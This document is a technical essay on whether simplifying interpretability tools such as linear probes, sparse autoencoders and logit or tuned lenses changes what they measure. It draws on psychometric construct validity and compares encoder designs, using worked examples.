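# Whether simplifying an interpretability tool changes what it measures

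## Interpretability tools and the ways they are simplified

Interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks produce their outputs. A network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers at each layer, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. To interpret them, researchers build small auxiliary models, mainly linear probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses. Researchers often remove or restrict parts of a tool so that it takes less compute to run or is easier to understand. The simpler tool may detect something slightly different in the network, and anyone who relies on its results needs to know whether it does.

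### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Vision models do the same for patches of an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose activations have 512 numbers each. Below, x stands for an activation.

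A feature is a property that the network is thought to represent, such as the text being in French. Single entries of x rarely match single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for a feature's direction, a fixed vector w along which x extends further when the feature is more strongly present. The dot product w·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, equals that extent times the length of w.

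The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent many more features than there are numbers in an activation. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a tool meant to detect one feature will also pick up some neighbouring features.

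### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a labelled property from activations. A researcher collects activations for some thousands of tokens, marks each token as French or not, and fits a vector w and a number b so that

score = w·x + b

comes out positive for the French tokens and negative for the rest. The number b is a bias term, a learned constant that has nothing to do with prejudice or with bias in the statistician's sense. It sets a threshold, since the score is positive exactly when w·x exceeds −b. The length of w sets a scale: doubling both w and b doubles every score and changes no verdict.

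Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but doesn't show whether the network uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a network with one hidden layer that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of z is the value of one hidden unit, called a latent. Each latent has a row of W_enc, which the encoder compares with the activation, and a column of W_dec, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. A latent fires when its value is above zero. There are usually more latents than numbers in the activation. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on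 a layer of 512 neurons.

Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a sparsity term that pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The classic sparsity term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a chosen constant. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but the count does not change when a weight changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training.

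The function g decides which latents stay on. Three versions are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and passes the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values, with k often between 32 and 150, and zeroes the others.
- JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise gives zero.

Much of the literature calls latents "features". The two terms need separate meanings here because the question is whether a latent labelled "French" fires when, and only when, the network represents French.

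A commentary printed in Bricken and colleagues' paper explains that detecting a feature, which the encoder does, and representing it, which the decoder does, have different requirements. To detect a feature, the encoder needs the direction that best separates it from similar features. The decoder needs the feature's own direction, regardless of what else lies nearby.

The two biases differ as well. The encoder bias sets a threshold for each latent, as in a probe. The decoder bias sets an origin: it is the reconstruction when no latent fires, and every latent's contribution counts from there. Bricken and colleagues also subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding. A line of algebra shows what that amounts to:

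W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

Subtracting a constant vector from the input of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shifts each latent's threshold. If a researcher deletes the encoder bias, b_enc, but keeps the subtraction, each latent still has a threshold, now set by the subtracted vector. The phrase "SAE without biases" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which constants were removed.

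### Lenses

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token and so gives every token a score. The logit lens applies that final step early:

token scores = W_U x

This assumes that the middle layers already use the coordinates of the last one, which they often do not. The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer,

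token scores = W_U(Ax + c)

where training chooses the matrix A and the bias c so that the resulting prediction comes close to the model's actual output. Put the identity matrix for A and zero for c, and the logit lens comes back. The logit lens is in that sense a simplified tuned lens, with its bias gone and its matrix frozen.

The Jacobian lens gets its matrix by another route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation shifts the final-layer activations at the same and later tokens, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a single matrix J for each layer, and it stands in for all the layers that follow:

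token scores = W_U norm(Jx)

Here norm is the model's own final rescaling step, and J has no added constant, or bias. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, even when the researchers averaged over as few as ten prompts. This result should not be attributed to the missing bias, because the tuned lens differs from the Jacobian lens in much more than the bias. It learns to predict the output, while the Jacobian lens measures an average causal effect.

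### What people take away

Three simplifications recur across these tools. They are easiest to see in small invented examples.

Dropping a bias removes a threshold or an origin. Suppose a probe for French has w = (2, 1) and b = −3. The activation (1, 0.5) scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the probe rejects it. Without b, the score is 2.5, so the probe accepts it. In practice, a researcher would more often retrain the probe without a bias, which allows training to adjust w to compensate. Whether this can compensate fully depends on where the activations lie.

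Tied weights make the decoder the transpose of the encoder, so each latent has the same vector for encoding and decoding. Suppose the direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for Spanish is (0.8, 0.6). With separate weights, the French latent can have (1, 0) in the decoder and (1, −4/3) in the encoder. The encoder vector's dot product with French is then 1, and with Spanish it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With tied weights and (1, 0) as the shared vector, Spanish text of unit strength gives the French latent a value of 0.8. A suitable threshold, which a bias can provide, would reduce that response to zero. This is one reason to be wary of tying the weights and dropping the biases in the same step.

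A norm constraint is a rule or penalty that fixes or limits the length of a tool's vectors. SAE designers usually fix each decoder vector at length 1, because otherwise training can reduce the L1 penalty without switching off any latents. For example, a latent with value 4 and a decoder vector of length 1 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with value 0.4 and a vector of length 10, but the second has a tenth of the L1 penalty. Fixing the lengths at 1 prevents this and also puts the values of different latents on a common scale.

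### Why people simplify

Saving memory explains tying an SAE's encoder and decoder weights, but not dropping its biases. For activations of 512 numbers, an SAE with 1,024 latents has 524,288 weights in each of its two matrices and a total of 1,536 numbers in its two bias vectors. Tying the weights removes about half of these parameters, while dropping both biases removes about 0.15 per cent.

The better reason for tying the weights is that it gives each feature a single direction. In an untied SAE, "the direction for French" could mean either the encoder vector or the decoder vector, and Cunningham and colleagues list removing this ambiguity among their reasons for tying. They also expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or nearly so. That may be right, but it is a claim about the network that a tied SAE assumes and therefore cannot test.

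Simplified tools also let a researcher work from the weights alone. If every latent is a single vector of length 1 with no bias, the dot product of two latents' vectors gives the response of one, before g is applied, to a unit of the other's direction. The researcher can compute these overlaps for the whole dictionary without running any text through the network. With a bias, the researcher needs data to tell whether an overlap of 0.8 makes the latent fire, because that depends on the threshold and on how strong activations usually are. Similarly, once the Jacobian lens's matrix J has been computed, multiplying it by W_U gives one vector per vocabulary token, and Gurnee and colleagues use those vectors directly to edit the model's activations.

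The two SAE papers of 2023 used different designs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used separate encoder and decoder weights, with biases on both steps. The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues had tied weights, normalised vectors and a bias on the encoder only. *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post from the Cunningham side, compares the two designs. The two papers are a poor test of how these design choices affect results, because the teams also worked on different language models and mostly on different parts of the layer. Neither design was based on careful testing of each part. Bricken and colleagues write that their modifications arose at different times and can interact, so they offer "intuition and anecdotal evidence" instead of rigorous ablations, which remove one component at a time.

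### The same score from different structure

The full version of a tool is the one without the constraint, and the simplified version is the same tool with it. Researchers usually compare the two by an average, such as a probe's accuracy or an SAE's reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. But a user needs to know whether, for a given feature, both versions have the same receptive field, meaning they fire on the same activations, and whether they make errors on the same cases.

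A probe and its simplified version can have the same average accuracy but detect different things. Suppose both are 95 per cent accurate on 1,000 tokens, half of which are inside negated phrases, 450 with "not" and 50 with "never". The full probe's 50 errors are scattered over the whole set, so it is a slightly noisy detector of negation. The simplified probe's 50 errors are all the cases of "never", so it detects the word "not" rather than negation in general.

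In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs with similar reconstruction and sparsity can pick out different concepts, because each choice of activation function g builds in an assumption about how concepts are laid out among the activations. On synthetic clusters of points, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions did badly at isolating a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the others. Their plain-language account of the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), concludes that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare what SAEs extract. They changed the activation function but left biases, tying and norms alone, so their result makes the worry about simplified tools reasonable without showing that any particular simplification causes the problem.

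More elaborate benchmarks may not settle the question either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four close variants of one SAE design from three random starting points each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between the variants that were larger than chance could explain, and four of those were plain reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The variants differed in how many nested sub-dictionaries they contained, so again none was a simplification in the sense used here. But if a full and a simplified version tie on such a benchmark, the most likely explanation may be that the benchmark cannot distinguish closely related SAEs.

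### Simplifying the tool, not the network

Researchers also simplify the networks they study, which can be confused with simplifying the tools because the vocabulary overlaps. Barez and colleagues distinguish tools that work on a finished network from interpretability by design, where engineers build the network to be easier to understand. One such method trains a language model while repeatedly setting all but its largest weights to zero. The resulting model has smaller circuits that are easier to read, but it generally performs worse than a dense model of the same size.

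Constraining a network changes what there is to find in it, and the network can adapt around the constraint. In an early attempt, designers gave a model an activation function that made its neurons compete, hoping each neuron would represent one concept. Many neurons did come closer to this, but other features remained mixed together at low strength in the suppressed neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified them again.

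Constraining an interpretability tool does not change the network it is applied to. A full probe and a simplified one receive the same activations, so any disagreement between them comes from the tools and how they were fitted, which makes the comparison tractable. Only this kind of simplification is considered here. It includes removing the bias from a probe of an ordinary language model, but not building the language model itself without bias terms. Some recent work changes both the tool and the network by fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE so that the activations fit the dictionary better. An SAE may well describe the fine-tuned model more faithfully, but that model is different from the one researchers originally wanted to inspect.

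## Stating what the tool is supposed to measure

When a full probe and a simplified one disagree about a token, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. That depends on what the score is supposed to mean, and a different definition can change whether the simplified probe counts as better or worse. The definition therefore comes before any training or testing.

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, part of a website that presents a framework for checking claims about how neural networks work internally, gives a further reason to state first what the tool is supposed to measure. Researchers sometimes name a component after the behaviour that led them to it, then treat the name as a finding. With SAEs, this happens when someone labels a latent "French" because it fires most strongly on French text, then cites the label as evidence that the network has a French feature. The problem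 is worse when comparing two SAEs, because if each version's latent is defined by its own top examples, both are right by definition and neither can fail the comparison.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty when testing for anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called the unobserved attribute behind a test score a "construct". They were writing about cases where no available standard for checking a test is fully adequate. Researchers studying a trained language model are in the same position, because they have no list of the model's features to check their results against.

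In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. Taken together, the test's other correlations favour anxiety. It correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network, and they wanted researchers to report a degree of validity rather than a pass or a fail.

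They also showed that the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "French" is just as ambiguous in a language model, where it could mean that the current token belongs to a French passage or that the model is about to write French. A latent that does not activate on the English request "Translate this into French" is correct under the first meaning but may be wrong under the second.

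*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow and misses part of the construct, as with the negation probe that caught "not" but missed "never". Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct consistently moves the scores, as when a French latent also fires on Spanish. A tool can have both faults at once. Both are systematic, so refitting the tool on fresh data of the same kind will probably reproduce them, and a researcher who checks only that the results are stable will miss them.

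Messick held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagreed in *The concept of validity*, arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validation should study how the attribute produces the score rather than how the score correlates with other things. A probe computes its score from the activation by simple arithmetic, so the uncertain step is how the feature produces the activation. By this definition, a probe that responds to accented letters would not be a valid measure of French, even if it were right on 99 per cent of ordinary text.

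Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into machine learning. One of their cases concerns models that select patients for extra medical care, using the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because they had different access to care. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

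Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, including convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same construct) and discriminant validity (independence from measures of different constructs). They warn that agreement between two measures gives false security if both rely on the same flawed proxy. A full probe and a simplified one trained on the same labels share any flaws in those labels, so their agreement cannot validate either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied the framework to language models that grade other models' answers. The framework is still applied to simplified interpretability tools mostly by analogy.

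### Four constructs for one tool

People use the same probe, SAE or lens to support at least four different claims.

The most modest claim is that the activation x contains decodable information, meaning that a specified kind of model can recover the property from it. The kind of model is part of the claim, because a linear probe with a bias may recover a property that a linear probe without one cannot. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give two examples of why decoding a property does not establish that the system uses it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

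Testing the stronger claim that the network uses a particular direction requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of the network's performance that is lost when a researcher replaces a component's activations with reference values. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A sufficiency score measures how well the component preserves the behaviour without the rest of the network. Neither score cleanly measures the component's role. Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component, by an amount that varies between inputs.

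SAE users often go further and treat a latent as one of the network's own features. They are assuming that the network's computation has natural parts and that the latent matches one of them. A direction halfway between the directions for French and Spanish might be easy to decode, and removing it might change the output, even if it isn't one of those parts.

The fourth construct, the network's current guess at its output, applies mainly to lenses. A lens trained to predict the final output can give an answer the network hasn't reached yet. Suppose a middle layer has represented "the capital of France" but the network hasn't yet looked up the answer. A flexible enough lens could learn to do the lookup itself and rank "Paris" first. It would then predict the output well but misreport the current guess. The tuned lens's extra matrix and bias therefore help more clearly with predicting the output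 than with reading the current guess. Experiments are needed to determine how much real tuned lenses have this problem.

### One simplification under two constructs

Dropping a bias can be harmless for one construct and damaging for another, as in this invented example. Suppose a network stores how French a token is in the first entry of its activation, and later layers read only that entry. French tokens have the activation (3, 1) and all others have (1, 1). A full probe can use weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = −2, which gives French tokens a score of 1 and the others −1.

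Now retrain the probe without b. The only weights that reproduce those scores are w = (1, −2):

French: 3 − 2 = 1

other: 1 − 2 = −1

The probe now uses the constant second entry in place of its bias. If the probe is supposed to measure decodable information, the simplified version does so equally well on these activations.

If the construct is the direction that the network uses, the simplified probe is badly off, because its w points 63 degrees away from (1, 0). Suppose a researcher tests w by removing each activation's component along it. The French activation becomes (2.8, 1.4) and the other becomes (1.2, 0.6). Their first entries still differ by 1.6, compared with 2 before, so later layers keep 80 per cent of the signal. The researcher may conclude that the network hardly uses the information. Removing the component along (1, 0) would have erased the difference.

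Deleting b without retraining leaves the direction at (1, 0) but changes the scores to 3 and 1, so the probe labels every token French.

### The precedent of shortened questionnaires

Psychologists often shorten long questionnaires to save time, and they have argued for decades about what the short version still measures. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the sins of short-form development*, found researchers too optimistic about how much validity carries over from the long form. They wanted short forms to meet a high standard of their own, though they did not oppose shortening. *Development of the Spence Children's Anxiety Scale* lists the procedures they recommended, which include keeping as much of the content as possible, testing the short form on a new sample and, where one score replaces several, checking whether the construct has narrowed.

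A short questionnaire can measure something narrower than intended and still have high reliability. Alley, Kadolkar and colleagues explain in *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales* that designers can meet the usual reliability cutoffs with very few questions by wording them almost identically. For example, three versions of "Do you worry a lot?" will get consistent answers, but none of them covers poor sleep or a racing heart. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that "High internal consistency may lower validity."

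Comparing the short form with the long one can hide what was lost in shortening, because the two share questions. *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults* reports very strong correlations between an 18-question scale and its two short forms. When the researchers compared each short form with only the questions it left out, the correlation was 0.70 for the nine-question form and 0.60 for the six-question form.

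Some evidence about the long form carries over to the short form. *Assessing content validity* describes a review of two short fatigue questionnaires whose questions came from a larger bank. The reviewers accepted the bank's evidence that its questions were relevant and easy to understand, but not its evidence that they covered fatigue as a whole, and rated the short forms' coverage as indeterminate. The same division seems right for SAEs. If a full SAE helped to show that a layer carries information about French, that finding still holds after the SAE is simplified, because it is about the layer. But evidence that the French latent covers all kinds of French text has to be gathered again for the simplified SAE.

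The analogy with shortening a questionnaire has limits. A reader can see which questions were cut from a questionnaire. An SAE without biases may keep the same number of latents, but training rearranges them all, so a reader can't tell from the list of deleted parameters what the tool has stopped detecting. Comparing the original and simplified versions is easier with SAEs, though, because a researcher can run both on exactly the same activations, whereas people get tired and remember their earlier answers.

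### What interpretability papers state

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten interpretability papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the evidence. None had a section setting them out, though six discussed them in part. Five papers supported a causal claim with a validation metric, such as how faithfully a proposed mechanism reproduces the model's behaviour, without stating the assumptions that link the two. Three more partly did so. Lin and Liu argue that such validation does not by itself show that the causal conclusion follows.

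The ten papers were chosen deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate a pattern but do not estimate how common it is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any, and a metric standing in for assumptions in 19 to 26, depending on how their disagreements were resolved. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for a dedicated section, so finding none is weak evidence about the full papers.

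Lin and Liu's argument is stronger than their counts, and it also applies to simplified tools, which they do not discuss. One assumption they list for SAEs is that the dictionary recovers the network's true features and not an arbitrary alternative. Tying the weights adds the assumption that the encoder and decoder can share a single direction for each feature. A low reconstruction error does not establish either assumption.

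Mechanistic Validity addresses a similar concern with a reporting rule, *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage*. Under this rule, researchers should state what a tool nominally measures, what it actually measures and how the two differ. The rule also covers a test in which a researcher uses a learned linear map to select part of an activation from one input, copies that part into the network's run on another input, and counts how often the output changes as predicted. Researchers should report this test's results with and without a constraint on which maps are allowed, side by side.

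In the criterion's hypothetical example, if the constrained version scores 0.48 and the unconstrained one 0.51, the constraint has lowered the score only slightly. If the scores are 0.48 and 0.89, the criterion allows two readings: the constrained score may be too low, or it may measure something more specific. The two readings favor different versions, and the scores alone cannot establish which reading is right. The unconstrained version is not always the better measure, because unconstrained nonlinear maps can score close to 1 even on random models, which have learned nothing for the test to detect.

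The project's introductory pages name no author or institution, so the project has no authority beyond its arguments, many of which come from older measurement theory. Its taxonomy page lists 16 May 2026 as its last update.

### If networks have no true features

A sceptic could object that the thing the tool is supposed to measure may not exist. Hu and colleagues write that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. They cite evidence that independently trained SAEs can learn different individual features even when those features occupy similar broader subspaces. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the larger SAE's latents were absent from the smaller one, and latents from larger SAEs could be broken down into combinations of latents from smaller ones.

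On Borsboom and colleagues' account, if the network has no French feature, no latent can measure it, so it makes no sense to ask whether a tied SAE measures it less well.

One reply draws on Messick's account, in which validity applies to a stated interpretation and use of a score. The claim "This score separates French from other text well enough to count French tokens" can be true or false whatever the network's natural parts are. Cronbach and Meehl also accepted constructs that only summarise a cluster of observations, as long as they yield predictions about new cases.

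The reply works for decodable information. It also works for a direction that the network uses, because intervening on the direction has a measurable result whether or not the direction is a natural unit. It does not work for the claim that a latent belongs to the network's own feature set, because part of that claim is that such a set exists. Someone who makes that claim needs evidence that the latent reappears across training runs and dictionary sizes. Without that evidence, they should limit the claim to a subspace.

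The reply can also be abused by defining the construct as whatever the latent fires on. Philosophers call this operationalism, the view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Mechanistic Validity points out that, under this view, two methods that find different circuits do not contradict each other, because they measure different things by definition. A full and a simplified SAE could not contradict each other either. The project prefers a moderate realism, in which the structures are real, the instruments are fallible and disagreement between instruments is informative.

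How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the work. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts the views of researchers Neel Nanda and Leo Gao. Nanda favours work on real models guided by empirical feedback, even with partial understanding. Gao defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for behaviour. Nanda's approach can often rely on decodable information or tested directions, while Gao's aim probably needs a more stable set of parts.

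### A template for the construct statement

The template below includes an invented example. The rows on what the score must cover and what it must ignore address Messick's two threats. The last row follows Mechanistic Validity's advice to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before collecting evidence. A researcher who also wants to use the probe's direction to change the model's behaviour needs a second statement, with a different construct and test.

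| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and constraint | Linear probe on layer 6, retrained without its bias |
| Construct | Decodable information: whether the current token belongs to a French passage |
| Where the claim applies | One named model, on web pages and chat in ten European languages, excluding code |
| Meaning of a score | Above zero means French; the size of the score has no meaning |
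| Use | Counting French tokens in chat logs |
| What it must cover | Formal French, slang, verse and French typed without accents |
| What it must ignore | Spanish, Italian and English text about France |
| What would count against the simplification | On held-out text, an error rate more than two percentage points above the full probe's in any group listed in the two rows above |

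## Working out on paper what a simplification rules out

A researcher who has stated what the tool is meant to measure can learn a good deal about a simplification before training anything. The researcher can first check whether the change restricts the tool or only writes the same tool in another way. If it does restrict the tool, the researcher can then derive the tool's receptive field, the activations on which it fires, and see which features it can no longer match.

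### Rewriting or restriction

Some changes look like simplifications but leave the tool exactly as it was. Take a probe with the score w·x + b. Append a constant 1 to every activation and make b the last entry of the weight vector:

(w₁, w₂, b)·(x₁, x₂, 1) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The new probe has no separate bias term, but it gives every activation the same score as before. Deleting b without appending the 1 to each activation would restrict the scores the probe can give.

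SAEs with a ReLU have a rewriting of their own. Multiply a latent's encoder row w and encoder bias b by a positive number c, and divide its decoder vector d by c. The latent's value grows by a factor of c and the shorter decoder vector cancels the growth:

ReLU(cw·x + cb) · d/c = ReLU(w·x + b) · d

This rescaling changes neither the reconstruction of any x nor the latent's receptive field, so the lengths of the vectors in a ReLU SAE are partly a matter of convention. After training, anyone can set every decoder vector to length 1 and lose nothing, if they adjust the encoder to match.

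The identity needs extra conditions with other activation functions. With JumpReLU, the latent's threshold must also be multiplied by c. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent values, so multiplying one latent's values by 10 can push another latent out of the top k. The identity therefore holds for TopK only if all latents share the same c.

Lenses offer a third case. A softmax turns a list of token scores, or logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Adding a constant a to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels:

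e^(s₁+a) / (e^(s₁+a) + e^(s₂+a) + …) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

A lens bias that raises every token's score equally is therefore redundant. But the tuned lens's bias passes through the unembedding matrix, which normally makes it add a different amount to each token's score, so dropping it restricts the lens.

### When a rewriting is neutral

These identities show that two versions of a tool can compute the same functions. Swapping one version for the other also requires that training have the same optimum and that the number the researcher reads off not change.

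Appending a 1 to the activations can change the optimum. Suppose a probe has a single input, which is 9 for an English token and 11 for a French one. Training fits the targets −1 and +1 by least squares and adds a penalty equal to the squared weight. With a separate bias that escapes the penalty, the solution is w = 2/3 and b = −20/3, which puts the boundary at 10, halfway between the tokens. Now store the bias as the weight on an appended 1. The penalty falls on it too, and −20/3 has become an expensive value. The solution moves to w ≈ 0.029 and b ≈ −0.19, with the boundary at about 6.7, so the probe labels both tokens French. The two probes could have computed exactly the same functions. (The rescaling identity breaks down in a similar way once training penalises the latents' values.)

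The reading can change even if the optimum doesn't. With c = 10, a rescaled latent fires on the same activations as before, but its values are ten times as large. This matters to a researcher who ignores values below 1 or ranks latents by their largest values, though not to one who only checks whether the latent fires. It also matters for steering, because setting the latent to 5 now moves the activation only a tenth as far.

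In practice, training an SAE does not reliably find the best solution. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the encoder by 10 and dividing the decoder by 10 makes each step rotate the encoder vector a hundred times less and the decoder vector a hundred times more. Two runs that start from equivalent SAEs may therefore end with different dictionaries.

### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues give the most detailed account of step two for SAEs. They show that the common choices of the encoder's activation function g are built from projections. A projection returns the point in a permitted set nearest to its input. Given (2, −1, 0.5), ReLU returns (2, 0, 0.5), the nearest point with no negative entries. TopK with k = 1 returns (2, 0, 0), the nearest point with no negative entries and at most one positive entry. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, each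 of which is a shifted projection.

Training an SAE therefore solves one optimization problem inside another. The outer problem is to find a dictionary that reconstructs activations well from few latents. In the inner problem, the encoder is limited to codes that its projection permits. For a latent to fire on only one concept, its receptive field has to fit the way that concept is laid out among the activations. So the shape of the receptive field implies an assumption about how the network lays out concepts.

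A ReLU latent fires wherever w·x + b is positive, which is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. Both designs therefore rely on linear separability, meaning that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others.

A TopK latent fires only if its score is among the k highest. Without biases, each comparison between two latents depends on the direction of the activation x but not on its length, because doubling x doubles both scores. The latent's receptive field is then a set of wedges, or hyperpyramids, that meet at the origin. If the SAE subtracts a vector before encoding, they meet at that vector instead. Such a latent can separate concepts by angle but can't tell a weak version of a direction from a strong one. TopK also allows the same number of latents for every activation, which suits a network whose concepts all vary in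 the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues compare the designs on two properties that real concepts may have. SpaDE, in the last row, is their own design for handling both.

| Encoder | Receptive field of one latent | Can isolate a concept that no flat boundary isolates? | Can adapt to concepts of different dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | No | Yes |
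| TopK | Wedges meeting at one point | To some extent, if the angles differ | No |
| SpaDE | Flat-sided regions around a prototype | Yes | Yes |

A ReLU latent can activate for a concept outside these limits, but it can't activate for that concept alone. Hindupur and colleagues overstate this result in their plain-language account, where they write that a latent will never activate for such a concept.

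SpaDE stands for sparsemax distance encoder. Each latent has a prototype, a point in the same space as the activations, and the encoder computes the squared distance from x to every prototype. A function called sparsemax then converts these distances into non-negative values that add up to 1. Only the latents with the nearest prototypes get values above zero, and the number of these active latents can vary.

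An example on a line shows how this changes the receptive field. With prototypes at 0, 4 and 8 and squared distances multiplied by 0.1, the three latents have the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at x = 1. The middle latent fires only for x between 0.75 and 7.25. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a point, so no single ReLU latent could fire only on that interval.

SpaDE also shows that equal expressive power doesn't guarantee similar latents. Hindupur and colleagues prove that SpaDE's style of dictionary can represent any dataset that ordinary sparse coding generates, provided the data is scaled down and one all-zero vector is added to the dictionary. In training, however, the two approaches produced quite different latents.

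### Four encoders on four kinds of data

The simplest experiment used six round clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. The clusters lay 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle that the outer ones form. Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE sparse autoencoders with 128 latents each, at a range of sparsity levels. They scored latents by F1, which equals 1 when a latent matches a concept perfectly. F1 combines precision (how much of what the latent fires on belongs to the concept) with recall (how much of the concept it fires on).

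The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

Geometry explains only part of these failures, because it sets an upper limit on performance and training may stop well below it. Any half-plane that contains a whole inner cluster must also contain at least one outer cluster, but a well-placed half-plane can contain only those two. A latent that fires on exactly two equal clusters has an F1 of about 0.67. Firing on three lowers the F1 to 0.5, so the trained latents did worse than their shape allowed. The TopK latents also fell short, since every cluster had its own angle and they could in principle have isolated all six.

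None of this showed up in the reconstruction error. The four designs ended with similar error, except that TopK's was much lower when many latents could fire. TopK achieved this by using two latents as coordinate axes for all the data, which gives an accurate reconstruction without picking out any cluster.

A second synthetic experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which had the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20 per cent of that cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. With k = 8, for example, the error was that low only for the 6-dimensional cluster. The other three designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20 per cent for nearly all clusters and settings.

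Hindupur and colleagues then ran tests on the activations of trained networks. For the semi-synthetic test, they trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order and used parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech, while TopK needed a different k for each. SpaDE used settings carried over from the synthetic clusters, while the others were represented by their best results from a search over settings, so unequal tuning does not explain SpaDE's lead here.

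The last test used DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the latents that best matched single classes, with an F1 of 1 for tench (a fish), English springer spaniels, French horns and gas pumps. Some of its latents also responded to parts of a scene, such as hands, fins, church windows and dogs' ears. Hindupur and colleagues show image maps of these parts only for SpaDE, so the F1 scores are better evidence than the maps that the other designs missed something.

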